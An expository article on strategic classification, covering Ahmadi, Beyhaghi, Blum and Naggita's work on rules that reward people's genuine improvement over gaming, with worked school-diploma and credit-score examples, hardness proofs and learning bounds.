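# Avrim Blum on rewarding genuine improvement over gaming in classification

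## Gaming, improvement and Goodhart's law

Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects know the rule and respond to it. A classifier here is any rule that accepts or rejects people based on what an institution can observe about them, such as a bank's credit check, a school's graduation requirements or an employer's first screen of job applicants. Avrim Blum, a computer scientist at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, has worked with Saba Ahmadi, Hedyeh Beyhaghi and Keziah Naggita on a version of the problem in which some responses improve only what the institution observes, while others make people better borrowers or graduates.

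*On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) starts with the example of a bank that grants loans. The bank computes each applicant's credit score from what it can observe and compares it with a cutoff. An applicant who falls a little short can change how she spreads her spending over her credit cards, which raises her score but leaves her as likely to default as before. Or she can take a money-management course, which may make her a safer borrower. Either way she gets the loan, and the bank may be unable to tell which kind of borrower she is.

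In this field, an agent is a person who faces a decision rule and can change, with some effort or expense, the information the rule uses. The decision-maker is the bank, school or other body that sets and publishes the rule. Rearranging the cards is gaming, a change that helps an agent pass the rule without making the agent truly qualified. Taking the course is improvement, a change that raises the agent's true qualification or skill.

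A true positive is an accepted agent who is truly qualified after responding to the rule, and a false positive is an accepted agent who is not. So an applicant who was a bad risk but became creditworthy by taking the course before she got the loan is a true positive. One who was a bad risk and only moved her card balances around is a false positive. An applicant who was already creditworthy but had to move her balances around to get past a badly drawn cutoff is still a true positive, since doing so did not make her any less able to repay.

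### The order of play

The decision-maker first publishes a rule. Each agent who would be rejected then finds the action that would get her accepted with the least effort or expense, and takes it only if acceptance is worth more to her than that. The decision-maker then accepts or rejects each agent based only on her resulting observable features. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds.

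The bank cannot reward the course directly, but it can influence an applicant's decision to take it by choosing which observable results to accept. Suppose a loan is worth 10 to her, rearranging her cards costs her 2 and the course costs her 6. If either action would qualify her, she rearranges the cards. If the bank stops considering card balances, the course becomes her cheapest way to qualify. She takes it because it still costs less than the loan is worth, and the bank gains a good borrower. If the course cost her 12, she would do nothing and the bank would correctly turn her away.

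Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, the paper that gave the field its name, thought that keeping a classification rule secret was a weak defence against gaming, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, added that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. Naggita (2026), in *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, gives a legal reason to publish the rule, citing the transparency provisions of the European Union's data protection regulation and its AI Act. It is still an idealisation to assume that agents know the rule fully and care only about cost and acceptance.

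### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people gain by scoring well on it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 article on British monetary policy that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the best-known version in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

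David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four kinds of failure under Goodhart's law, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. In the regressional kind, the measure and the goal differ somewhat, and selecting hard on the measure selects partly for the difference. For example, a basketball team that drafts on height alone will get some tall players who play badly. In the extremal kind, the relation between measure and goal breaks down at extreme values. In the causal kind, the measure correlates with the goal but does not cause it, so raising the measure does not advance the goal. In the adversarial kind, other people with their own aims game the chosen measure.

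Strategic classification deals with the adversarial kind of Goodhart's law, but the causal kind suggests a way to reward improvement. Rearranging credit cards can game a credit score because tidy card use correlates with creditworthiness but doesn't cause it. If every feature in the score were a cause of repayment, agents could raise their scores only by becoming better borrowers.

The 2022 loan paper doesn't use the term "Goodhart's law", but work it builds on does. Hardt and colleagues presented gaming as a consequence of the law. In their example, the number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, but if a school used that number in admissions, parents could fill an attic with books that nobody reads. Kleinberg and Raghavan also invoked the law, but warned against treating every effort to score well as gaming. Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues went further in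 *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms* (2020). They observed that someone who takes Goodhart's law seriously may come to see people's attributes as fixed and every response to a rule as hiding the truth. Yet a student who responds to an admissions test by learning the material becomes a better candidate.

Goodhart returned to the subject nearly half a century later in *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), which studies prediction formulas that analysts fit to unmanipulated data and then apply to people who can alter their inputs at a known cost. For certain kinds of cost, the paper proposes judging each candidate formula on the data as people would have manipulated them if that formula had been in use. This protects the prediction but does not encourage applicants to improve, for example by taking a course.

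### Earlier approaches

The early papers differ mostly on what the decision-maker should try to achieve. In Hardt and colleagues' game, a player called Jury publishes a rule *f*, and a player called Contestant responds by changing his input from *x* to Δ(*x*). Jury's payoff is the probability that *f*(Δ(*x*)) = *h*(*x*), where *h* gives the true classification. Because the true classification depends only on the original *x*, the game treats every change as gaming. A bank that lends to someone who became creditworthy in response to its rule is counted as making a mistake. This seems right for spam, on which Hardt and colleagues ran their experiments, but it is a strange standard for schools, where students can respond by learning.

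Kleinberg and Raghavan asked instead how to steer one agent's effort. In their example, a student with a fixed budget of effort can study, which raises both her test and homework marks. She can also cheat on the test or look up homework answers online, but each of these raises only one of the two marks. The teacher chooses how much each mark counts. They proved that if some grading rule under which higher marks never lower the grade can induce a given division of effort, a weighted sum of the marks can too.

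Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) showed in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that telling improvement from gaming is a causal question. Suppose an employer favours programmers with many open-source contributions. This rule encourages improvement if contributing makes people more skilled, but it encourages padding if skilled people simply contribute more. Both cases can produce the same data. Miller and colleagues proved that designing rules that reward improvement is, in general, as hard as discovering the causal structure behind the features. They also found an exception to the advice to use only causal features, since a rule based on a symptom can still prompt improvement if changing the cause along with the symptom is easier than faking the symptom alone.

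Haghtalab and colleagues sought to maximise the average true quality of a population of agents after they respond to the scoring rule, which is equivalent to maximising total improvement. When quality is a weighted sum of features and the decision-maker sees only some of them, the best weighted-sum score gives each visible feature its true weight. A pass mark makes the problem harder because only agents just below it have a reason to change their features, so the best rule depends on the agents' initial features.

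### What Blum's group changed

The 2022 paper combines a yes-or-no decision with agents who start from different places, and evaluates the decision rule by counting true and false positives. A school can only give or withhold the diploma, whereas the teacher in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model can give finely graded rewards. Under a graded score, every extra point is worth having, wherever an agent starts, but a single pass mark can lead one agent to do nothing, another to take a useful course and a third to cheat, depending on how far each is from passing.

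Haghtalab and colleagues had already studied yes-or-no rules and varied starting points, but they measured success by total improvement. Ahmadi and colleagues depart from that work most clearly by seeking as many true positives as possible with few false positives, and for much of the paper they allow no false positives. A rule that leads a thousand very unqualified loan applicants to improve slightly, and then accepts them all, may do well on total improvement while leaving the bank with a thousand bad loans. Ahmadi and colleagues study two settings. In the first, the decision-maker picks from a list of criteria, any of which is enough to pass. In the second, agents have numerical features and the rule may be a weighted score with a cutoff.

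In both settings the decision-maker already knows, or can learn from watching agents, which actions lead to true qualification. Given Miller and colleagues' result, that is a large assumption. The 2022 paper covers what to do once the decision-maker has answered this causal question, and a bank that answers it wrongly will get a rule that is optimal for a different population.

The same four authors had earlier studied the problem with agents who could game but not improve. Ahmadi was then at the University of Maryland, and Beyhaghi had recently joined the Toyota institute as a postdoctoral researcher. Naggita was also at the institute, where she later completed a doctorate under Blum and the roboticist Matthew Walter. *The Strategic Perceptron* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2020), which appeared at a conference in 2021, studies the Perceptron, a classic algorithm that learns a dividing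 line between two groups by adjusting the line after each mistake. If some line separates the groups with a gap on both sides, the ordinary Perceptron makes only a limited number of mistakes, but that guarantee fails when agents game.

The counterexample needs three people in a plane. A, at (−1, 0), should be rejected; B, at (0, −1), should be accepted; and C, at (−0.5, −1), should be rejected. Each can pretend to be up to 0.5 away from their true position. After a mistake on A, the algorithm accepts everyone whose first coordinate is at least zero. B qualifies without pretending, and C gets in by pretending to be at B's position. The algorithm then tilts the line to correct its mistake, leaving B about 0.71 from acceptance, which is too far to reach. After wrongly rejecting B, it tilts the line back, and C can get in again. If B and C keep arriving in turn, this goes on forever, although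 a line exists that would sort all three correctly (it lets B pretend his way in and keeps the other two out). The repaired algorithm uses surrogate points in place of reported positions and requires a positive score for acceptance. This bounds the number of mistakes again, even when the algorithm does not know in advance how far people can misreport their positions.

Nobody in that paper becomes better qualified. The later work allows people to improve, and Naggita's thesis sets out the aims of that work. People should be able to form accurate beliefs about the systems that judge them, so that they can improve or get a good outcome as easily as possible. The systems should encourage improvement and discourage gaming while still doing their original job, such as classifying accurately. Naggita credits Blum with distilling her "long and often unfocused thoughts" into the ideas behind the papers.

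### Where the field stands

Podimata's survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) sorted the literature into three categories: robustness to gaming, fairness, and improvement and causality. Blum's group appears in all three, with the Perceptron paper under robustness, the 2022 classification paper under causality, and a paper on setting target levels for skill under fairness. Podimata's main complaint is that, despite all the theory, the field still has to find a concrete domain in which anyone could deploy these methods and compare them with the alternatives. She also notes that real people seldom know the full rule. One response is *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025), which applies Kleinberg and Raghavan's question to yes-or-no decisions and lets agents be unsure of both the rule and what causes what.

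Other recent work treats the results of gaming and improvement as uncertain. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025), gaming takes little effort and tends to raise an agent's score a little, while improvement takes more effort and tends to raise it further. An agent just under the threshold is therefore inclined to game, while one further down may find that only improvement gives a decent chance of acceptance. A firm that foresees this sets a stricter threshold than one that doesn't, which moves unqualified agents towards improvement. The firm does so purely for profit, and it also leaves gaming open to qualified agents whose scores understate their qualifications, since it earns money by accepting them. If fairness rules require a firm that ignores these responses to equalise outcomes between groups, it can end up weakening the disadvantaged group's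 incentive to improve.

In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) try to avoid specifying in advance which features count as improvement. They assume that an agent who moves to new feature values becomes as likely to be qualified as people who already had those values. For a single feature, they prove that the best cutoff is at least as high as the one for a population that never responds, and no higher than the one for a population that only games. A decision-maker who treats all change as gaming may therefore set the cutoff too high, but not too low. The result depends heavily on the assumption, which Shrivastava and colleagues defend for features that reflect real skills or credentials. In the example of the books in the attic, the assumption would imply that buying the books makes the child a better student.

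## Choosing which criteria to accept: a school's graduation rules

To illustrate choosing from a list of criteria, Ahmadi and colleagues describe a school that prepares students for many different careers and so wants several routes to a diploma, such as different majors. The school must decide which routes to accept, and it knows from the start which ones each student would complete by improving and which by gaming.

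### The general discrete model

Ahmadi and colleagues call this the general discrete model and draw it as a graph, with the agents (here, students) on the left and the criteria on the right. Each criterion is one observable way of passing. A line, or edge, joins a student to a criterion if she could meet it at a cost lower than the value of acceptance to her. Each edge has a cost and a colour, which is blue if she would be truly qualified after meeting the criterion and red if she would not. Once the school has chosen its criteria, each student with an edge to at least one of them meets the one with the lowest cost to her and graduates. The other students do not graduate.

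Each edge has its own colour, so the same criterion can be blue for one student and red for another. One student may learn a good deal from making a coursework portfolio, while her classmate buys his online. Costs and the value of the diploma can also differ between students in any way. The main restriction, which matters a great deal, is that the criteria come from a finite list.

The school wants as many students as possible to take blue edges and none to take red ones. Here, a set of criteria is "clean" if no student takes a red edge under it.

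Suppose there are four students and three possible criteria: a portfolio (A), a supervised work placement (B) and an exam (C). A dash means that the student either can't meet the criterion or wouldn't find it worth the effort.

| Student | A: portfolio | B: placement | C: exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, red | 2, blue | – |
| Ben | 1, blue | – | 2, red |
| Cal | – | 3, blue | 1, blue |
| Dee | – | 1, blue | – |

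Ana would buy her portfolio but would learn a trade on a placement. Ben would write his own portfolio but would pass the exam only by memorising old answers. Cal would learn from either the exam or the placement.

### The deletion algorithm

Ahmadi and colleagues' algorithm begins by accepting every criterion on the list. It then goes through the agents one at a time, and whenever an agent's easiest edge to a remaining criterion is red, it deletes that criterion. It repeats this until it gets through all the agents without deleting any criteria or has none left.

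When the school accepts all three criteria, Ana buys a portfolio, so the algorithm removes A. Ben would have written a portfolio himself, but now his only option is to memorise exam answers, so the algorithm removes C too. Cal, who would have studied for the exam at a cost of 1, now takes the placement at a cost of 3, and Ana and Dee take it too. Nobody games B, so the algorithm stops. The school has three true positives and no false positives, but it rejects Ben.

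Ben is an improvable agent, meaning an unqualified agent who has the means to become truly qualified. He could have done so at a cost of 1 through the portfolio route, which the school closed because of Ana. The school sees only the finished portfolio, so it cannot accept portfolios from Ben and refuse them from Ana.

Ben's case also shows why a school can't judge its criteria one at a time. If Ana leaves the class, the full list is clean, because Ben writes his portfolio, Cal studies for the exam and Dee does her placement. If the school then drops the portfolio, Ben starts gaming the exam. So removing a criterion from a clean set can create gaming, which is what Ahmadi and colleagues mean when they say that clean sets are not "downward closed".

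The algorithm is fast because every pass through the students deletes at least one criterion, except a final pass that finds nothing to delete. A school with 20 criteria and 500 students therefore needs at most 20 passes, or 10,000 checks of a student's easiest option. Trying every combination of the 20 criteria would require testing 1,048,576 sets.

### Why the result is the best clean set

The proof first shows that this simple algorithm never deletes a criterion early on that would have been harmless in some smaller set, which isn't obvious because deletions can cause new gaming. It then shows that the surviving set does at least as well as any other clean set.

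Suppose a set *Q* includes at least one deleted criterion, and let *p* be the member of *Q* that the algorithm deleted first. The algorithm deleted *p* because it was some agent's easiest option among the criteria then remaining, and her edge to it was red. Those criteria included all of *Q*, so if the school accepts only *Q*, *p* is still her easiest option and she still games it. Therefore, no clean set can contain a deleted criterion.

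It follows that every clean set lies inside the surviving set. An agent who becomes a true positive under some clean set can therefore also reach the surviving set, because it contains every criterion in that clean set. If the surviving set also contains a criterion that is easier for her, she switches to it, but her new edge must be blue, because nobody takes a red edge into the surviving set. So the surviving set keeps every true positive that any clean set could produce. The algorithm can visit the agents in any order and reach the same result, since only one clean set can contain all the others.

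This result is stronger than maximizing the number of true positives, because it holds for each student separately. If any clean set makes a particular student a true positive, the surviving set does too. A school could therefore give some students more weight, perhaps because they are training for jobs that are hard to fill, and the same set would still be best.

The same reasoning applies to fairness between groups. A school that cares about its worst-served group might aim for max-min fairness, which means maximising the smallest number of true positives in any group. The surviving set achieves this without the usual trade-off, because it gives every group its highest possible number of true positives at once. Suppose Ana and Ben come from one neighbourhood, and Cal and Dee from another. The school graduates one student from the first and two from the second, and no clean set would graduate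 both Ana and Ben.

A rule can be max-min fair in this sense and produce very unequal results. If every student in a neighbourhood were like Ben, none of them would graduate, and the rule would still be max-min fair, because fairness applies only to the sets of criteria that produce no false positives.

The surviving set also requires as little effort from each student as any clean set can, because adding criteria never makes a student's easiest option harder. Cal still needs 3 units of effort to earn a diploma that would have taken him 1 if Ben had not been tempted to game the exam.

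### Where the problem becomes hard

Adding a fifth student, Eve, shows how severe the ban on false positives can be. Eve can meet only the placement criterion, B, and would do so by having an uncle sign the forms. The algorithm now deletes B as well, and the school graduates nobody. Keeping B would have given the school three good graduates and one bad one, which most schools would surely prefer.

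It seems natural, then, to allow up to *k* false positives and maximise true positives within that limit. Ahmadi and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard. A fast method for every case of an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. One example, from Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. The question of whether such a fast method exists, known as P versus NP, remains open.

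The proof turns a known NP-hard problem, Max-*k*-Cover, into a school's problem. The task in Max-*k*-Cover is to pick *k* sets from a collection of overlapping sets so that together they cover as many elements as possible. In the proof, each set becomes a criterion. Each element becomes a student who can meet exactly the criteria whose sets contain that element, always by improving. For each set, the proof also adds one student who can meet only that set's criterion, and only by gaming. Each criterion the school accepts therefore adds exactly one false positive, so a limit of *k* false positives restricts the school to *k* criteria. The true positives are the students whose elements the chosen sets cover.

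Suppose the sets are {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}, and the school tolerates two false positives. Accepting the first and last criteria produces six true positives, while the other pairs produce five and four. The best choice is easy to see with three criteria, but nobody knows a method that always finds it in reasonable time when there are thousands.

A school that tolerates no false positives must drop every criterion that attracts a gamer, which in this example means all of them. The choice is harder if the school tolerates some, because it must then decide which gamers to accept, and the value of each choice depends on the others. Ahmadi and colleagues mention a closely related problem in which the decision-maker can attach a different payment to each criterion. Maximising the decision-maker's payoff in that problem is also NP-hard.

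How much NP-hardness should worry a real school depends on how many criteria it is considering. NP-hardness concerns solving every possible case exactly, including very large and awkward ones. A school with 20 criteria could have a computer try all of the roughly one million combinations and pick the best one that stays within the number of false positives the school will accept.

The problem also becomes hard if the school allows no false positives but can invent its own criteria. Suppose each student has numerical features, some of which she can raise only by improving and some by gaming. A criterion is a target point, which is a list of minimum values for all the features. If the school has a finite list of target points, it can work out the cost and colour of every edge from the students' starting points, and the deletion algorithm applies as before. If it can choose any points in space,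 even deciding whether some set of points would make every student a true positive is NP-hard.

This proof uses the hitting set problem, which asks for the smallest group of elements that includes at least one member of every set in a collection. Ahmadi and colleagues construct an example with one improvement feature for each element, a single gaming feature, one ordinary student for each set, and one special student. Every student needs 2*k* units of improvement to qualify and can achieve at most that much.

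The special student starts at 0 on the improvement features and at a high value on the gaming feature. The ordinary students start at 0 on the gaming feature, but they can fake the special student's value for slightly less than the diploma is worth. Each ordinary student starts at 1 on the improvement features in her own set and at 2*k* on the other improvement features. She will therefore reach the special student's target point by gaming unless it requires more than 1 on some feature in her set.

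To keep all the ordinary students away, the special target must include such a demand on at least one feature from every set, so those features form a hitting set. The special student can manage only 2*k* units in total, which limits the number of demands. So if every student can become a true positive, there must be a hitting set of at most 2*k* elements. Conversely, if there is a hitting set of *k* elements, the school can demand a value of 2 on each of them, which the special student can just manage and the ordinary students can't fake. It is NP-hard to distinguish cases with a hitting set of size *k* from cases with none even of size 2*k*, so the school's problem is NP-hard too.

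The introduction to Naggita's thesis, in a passage about the finite list, describes maximising true positives with no false positives as NP-hard. But the theorems later in the thesis match the 2022 paper. With a finite list and no false positives, the deletion algorithm solves the problem quickly. The problem is NP-hard if the school tolerates some false positives, or if its criteria can be any points in space.

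### What the school has to know

This assumes that the school can draw the graph. It would have to know which actions each student could take, what each action would require of her and whether it would make her qualified, even for actions she never takes. A school that knew this much about its students would have little need for graduation criteria. Shrivastava and colleagues raise a similar objection to earlier work in general, writing that separating improvement from manipulation beforehand "demands domain knowledge often unavailable in practice".

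Ahmadi and colleagues reduce what the school must know in two ways. In the full-information version, the school studies a random sample of students in depth, draws the graph for them alone and runs the deletion algorithm on it. It then applies the surviving criteria to everyone. The sample needs to contain at least

(1/ε) × (|*P*| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

students, where |*P*| is the number of criteria on the list. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of all students who become false positives is then at most ε, and the share who become true positives is at most ε below what the best clean set for the whole population would achieve. For 20 criteria, with ε and δ both set to 0.05, this comes to about 340 students. The number is the same for a town as for a whole country.

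If more than 5% of all students would game a set of criteria, the chance that none of 338 random students would game it is about 3 in 100 million. There are just over a million possible sets, so the chance that any such set shows no gaming in the sample is about 3%. Otherwise, at most 5% of all students can be false positives. The algorithm preserves true positives because it deletes a criterion only when a real student would game it. The set it keeps therefore includes every criterion in the best set that nobody in the population would game, and accepts at least as many students as that set.

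The school still has to know every option open to each of those 340 students. In the partial-information version, the school publishes its criteria, lets students respond, and observes only which criterion each one meets and whether she turns out to be truly qualified. It begins by accepting every criterion on the list. As soon as a student games one, the school deletes that criterion and starts again with a new batch of students. When no one in a batch games a criterion, the school keeps the criteria that remain.

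Each batch contains (1/ε) × ln(|*P*|/δ) students, which is about 120 in the same example. Since the school can delete at most 20 criteria, it needs at most about 2,400 students, and the guarantee is the same as before. The school has to start a new batch after each deletion because students may respond differently to the shorter list, as Ben did when the portfolio was removed.

While the school learns which criteria to accept, it gives some diplomas to unqualified students. It drops a criterion after each of these mistakes, so it makes at most 20, provided that it finds out about each graduate before the next student chooses. That condition is hard to meet. A bank may learn within a year or two that a loan has gone bad, but a school that has to watch its graduates' careers could give diplomas to several whole classes before it discovers a problem. Ahmadi and colleagues suggest testing whether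 each student is qualified. But a school with a reliable test might as well make it the graduation requirement, unless the test is too expensive to give to everyone.

The algorithm also makes no allowance for chance, because it treats a single unqualified graduate as proof that someone has gamed the criterion. Suppose that 1% of students who take a good route turn out to be unqualified for reasons unrelated to gaming. A batch of 120 would then pass without a failure only about 30% of the time, so the school would often delete good criteria. Anyone using the method on real students would need to require several failures before deleting a criterion, which would take more students and give more diplomas to unqualified ones.

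*Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation*, a later paper by Shao, Blum and Montasser (2023), considers a college whose applicants can take easier classes, retake the SAT or change schools. Applicants differ in how much they can alter their features, and the college doesn't know these limits in advance. The paper gives bounds on the number of mistakes and on the number of examples needed to learn a good rule. Its applicants can only game the rule, whereas in the 2022 model the school also has to learn which routes make students better.

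No learning method can do much better in the worst case. Ahmadi and colleagues proved that the number of students needed grows at least in proportion to |*P*|/ε, even if the school wants only three quarters of the best possible true positives and needs to succeed only half the time. In their construction, every criterion attracts improvers, and a randomly chosen quarter of the criteria also attract a few gamers. The school can't learn which criteria are bad by watching the improvers, so it has to wait for the gamers, who are rare. If it stops early, it must either drop so many criteria that it loses too many good students or keep some bad criteria it hasn't discovered.

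The full-information method therefore needs as few students as possible, up to a constant factor, and the partial-information method needs more by a logarithmic factor. A school that doubles its list of criteria, or halves the share of bad diplomas it will tolerate, should expect to need about twice as many students to learn from. The lower bound describes this growth but gives no useful minimum for a small school. With the constant used in the proof, 20 criteria and ε = 0.05 would give a minimum of about two students.

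## Setting a credit score and its cutoff

A bank that scores applicants has more freedom than a school choosing from a list, because it chooses both how much each feature counts and where to put the cutoff. Ahmadi and colleagues study this case in what they call the linear model.

Each applicant starts with a list of numerical features, *x*. She is truly qualified if a weighted sum of her features, *a\**·*x*, is at least *b\**, where no weight is negative. Raising feature *j* costs *c*[*j*] per unit, lowering it is free, and a loan is worth 1 to her. The bank publishes a rule of the same form, *a*·*x* ≥ *b*, but its weights and cutoff can differ from the true ones.

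The bank, like the school, already knows which features are improvement features and which are gaming features. If an applicant raises a gaming feature, the bank sees the higher value, but her true qualification still depends on the value she started with. A gaming feature can still have a large weight in the true rule if it correlates with being a good borrower, as tidy card use does.

### Which feature applicants change

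Suppose an applicant is *s* points short of the cutoff. Closing the gap with feature *j* alone takes *s*/*a*[*j*] units and costs *s* × *c*[*j*]/*a*[*j*]. The cost of mixing features is a weighted average of these single-feature costs, so no mix costs less than the best single feature. She therefore puts all her effort into the feature with the largest *a*[*j*]/*c*[*j*], which gives the most points per unit of cost. Weights and costs are the same for everyone, so everyone who responds changes the same feature.

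If that feature under the true rule is an improvement feature, the bank should publish the true rule. Applicants who are already qualified are accepted without changing anything, those who can become qualified do so, and the rest are rejected. No other rule, linear or not, can do better.

The difficulty arises when gaming is the easiest way to gain points. Let *x*₁ be an applicant's skill at managing money, an improvement feature, and *x*₂ the tidiness of her card use, a gaming feature. Raising either by one unit takes one unit of effort, and the true rule is *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ ≥ 10. A unit of effort adds one point if spent on skill and two if spent on tidiness, so everyone who responds to this rule games.

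Fay starts at (7, 1), with a true score of 9. She could become qualified by raising her skill to 8, at a cost of 1, but she can get the loan by tidying her cards by half a unit, at a cost of 0.5. She does that and becomes a false positive.

The bank can stop her by raising the cutoff to 12. Gaining more than two points isn't worth it to get a loan, so nobody who starts below 10 will reach 12, but everybody who starts at 10 or above can. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that adding the largest *a\**[*j*]/*c*[*j*] to the true cutoff always accepts exactly the people who were qualified at the start. If every feature is a gaming feature, no rule can do better. But under this rule Fay does nothing, even though she could have become a good borrower.

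A third rule, *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≥ 9, gives the two features equal weight. Fay needs one more point, which costs 1 on either feature. Ahmadi and colleagues assume that agents choose improvement over gaming when the costs are equal, and that they move even if they only break even. Fay therefore moves to (8, 1), where her true score is 10.

The same rule misclassifies two other applicants. Gus, at (8, 0), raises his skill to 9 and gets a loan, although his true score is only 9. Hana, at (2, 4), is already qualified, but she is three points short under the new rule, which is more than she can make up. The last two columns of the table show true positives minus false positives for two groups of 70 applicants.

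| Rule | Fay (7, 1) | Gus (8, 0) | Hana (2, 4) | 50 like Fay, 10 like Gus, 10 like Hana | 10 like Fay, 10 like Gus, 50 like Hana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ ≥ 10 | false positive | false positive | true positive | −50 | 30 |
| *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ ≥ 12 | rejected | rejected | true positive | 10 | 50 |
| *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≥ 9 | true positive | false positive | wrongly rejected | 40 | 0 |

The equal-weight rule is best when most applicants resemble Fay, and the raised cutoff is best when most resemble Hana. The true rule is never the best of the three. So a bank needs to know who will apply before it can choose its rule, even if it knows exactly what makes a good borrower.

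### Finding a good rule

No linear rule can deal correctly with all three applicants. To make Fay improve, a rule must give skill at least as much weight as tidy cards, and its cutoff must be exactly the score of (8, 1), because she becomes qualified only there and can go no further. But under any such rule, Gus can be accepted by moving to (9, 0), which scores at least as high as (8, 1). Hana is rejected because the best position she can reach, (3, 4), scores below the cutoff.

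For larger problems, Ahmadi and colleagues use a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The bank first sorts the applicants into those already qualified, those who could become qualified and those who could not. It then takes each improvement feature *j* in turn and looks for weights and a cutoff that meet these conditions:

- Feature *j* gives at least as many points per unit of cost as any other feature.
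- Every qualified applicant can afford to reach the cutoff, and no hopeless one can.
- Every improvable applicant can afford to reach the cutoff, but doesn't reach it before becoming truly qualified.

If the program finds a solution for any feature, the bank has a perfect linear rule. If it fails for all of them and there is someone to improve, no such rule exists. Deciding whether a perfect rule exists is much easier here than for arbitrary criteria, where the problem is NP-hard. But if there is no perfect rule, the bank still has to decide which mistakes to accept.

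With one improvement feature and one gaming feature, a short algorithm finds the linear rule with the most true positives minus false positives. One candidate is the true rule with its raised cutoff. The others all set the weights equal to the costs, which gives the gaming feature as much weight as possible without giving applicants a reason to game rather than improve. Each of these rules sets its cutoff at the highest score that one of the applicants could reach. In the example, the cutoffs are 9, for Fay and Gus, and 7, for Hana. A cutoff of 7 accepts Fay and Gus as they are, and gives a difference of −50 in the first group and 30 in the second. The algorithm therefore chooses the equal-weight rule with a cutoff of 9 for the first group and the raised true rule for the second.

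A nonlinear rule can do better. If the bank accepts anyone with at least (8, 1) or at least (2, 4), it gets both Fay and Hana, though Gus can still game his way to (8, 1). In the first group this scores 50 instead of 40. Ahmadi and colleagues give another algorithm for two features that finds the best set of such target points with no false positives. It takes applicants in order of their gaming feature, lowest first, and gives each a target that she can reach by improvement alone. If someone with a lower gaming feature would game his way to that target, the algorithm raises the target's gaming feature until he no longer would.

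This can force an honest applicant to game a little. Ivan, at (7.5, 1), would be qualified if he reached (8, 1). Jo, at (8, 0.2), can't afford to become qualified, but she could fake her way to the same point for 0.8. If the bank asks for (8, 1.25) instead, Jo would have to pay 1.05, so she gives up. Ivan pays 0.75, of which 0.5 goes on becoming a better borrower and 0.25 on tidying his cards, which he has to do only because the bank is keeping Jo out.

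### What qualified people pay

The raised cutoff is also expensive for Hana. She was qualified from the start, but she must now spend 1 on tidying her cards, which is all the loan is worth to her. The linear model counts her as a true positive and ignores the expense. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, object to this way of judging rules. They define the social burden of a rule as the average cost that truly qualified people would have to pay to be accepted:

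*B*₊(*f*) = E[ min over accepted *x′* of *c*(*x*, *x′*) | *y* = 1 ]

In Milli and colleagues' model, nobody's qualification changes, and the institution accepts people whose probability of being qualified (*y* = 1), judged from their features, is above some cutoff. Without gaming, the most accurate cutoff is 0.5. They proved that any cutoff that does better than 0.5 once people respond must be higher and impose a larger social burden. The institution's best cutoff is also the most burdensome one it could have reason to choose.

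They conclude that institutions should often settle for something in between. In the loan example, a cutoff of 11 would require Hana to spend 0.5 instead of 1 and still keep Gus out, but Fay could again qualify by gaming. The objection is weaker when the effort is useful, since Fay's spending under the equal-weight rule makes her a better borrower. But that rule is even harder on Hana, who would need to spend 3 to pass.

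The burden can also fall unequally. If one group's costs are κ times another's and their qualified members are otherwise alike, the gap in burden is (κ − 1) times the better-off group's burden, so it can only grow as the cutoff rises. A gap also appears when costs are equal but one group's qualified members tend to have lower scores. Milli and colleagues found this pattern in 301,536 American credit scores, where Black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. When they assumed a fixed cost for each extra point, the gap in burden widened as the cutoff rose, whatever cost they chose. They observed the difference in scores, but the size of the gap in burden depends on the assumed cost, which nobody measured.

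Subsidising the group with higher costs can leave everyone worse off, according to a result described in Podimata's survey. In Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's more hopeful model, a firm that anticipates people's responses can satisfy a fairness rule and largely preserve each group's incentive to improve. However, they assume that the groups have similar costs, which is often untrue in the cases that worry Milli and colleagues.

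### Strictness when every change is real

If nobody can game the score, a cutoff that is somewhat too high may not reduce accuracy. Attias, Blum and colleagues (2025) study this case in *PAC Learning with Improvements*, using the standard theory of how many examples a learner needs to find a good rule. Suppose that people who score at least θ on a hiring test can do the job, and that anyone can raise their real skill by up to *r*. Then any cutoff from θ to θ + *r* gives zero error.

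Suppose θ is 60, *r* is 5, and the employer sets the cutoff at 64. Everyone who reaches 64 can do the job. Someone who starts at 61 can study and pass, and so can someone who starts at 59, becoming qualified on the way. A cutoff of 58 would be much worse, because someone at 55 could work up to 58 and get a job she can't do.

Whether the error is zero depends on what counts as an error. Attias and colleagues count a person as an error if she is accepted but unqualified after responding, or if she is qualified but can't reach the cutoff. They don't count the effort that the person at 61 has to make, which Milli and colleagues wanted to measure. Nor do they count someone at 57, who could have reached 60 and become qualified but has no reason to try when the cutoff is 64. Attias and colleagues introduce a separate measure for this missed improvement, and show that in a model with a finite number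 of possible positions, a learner with enough examples can bring both error and missed improvement to zero.

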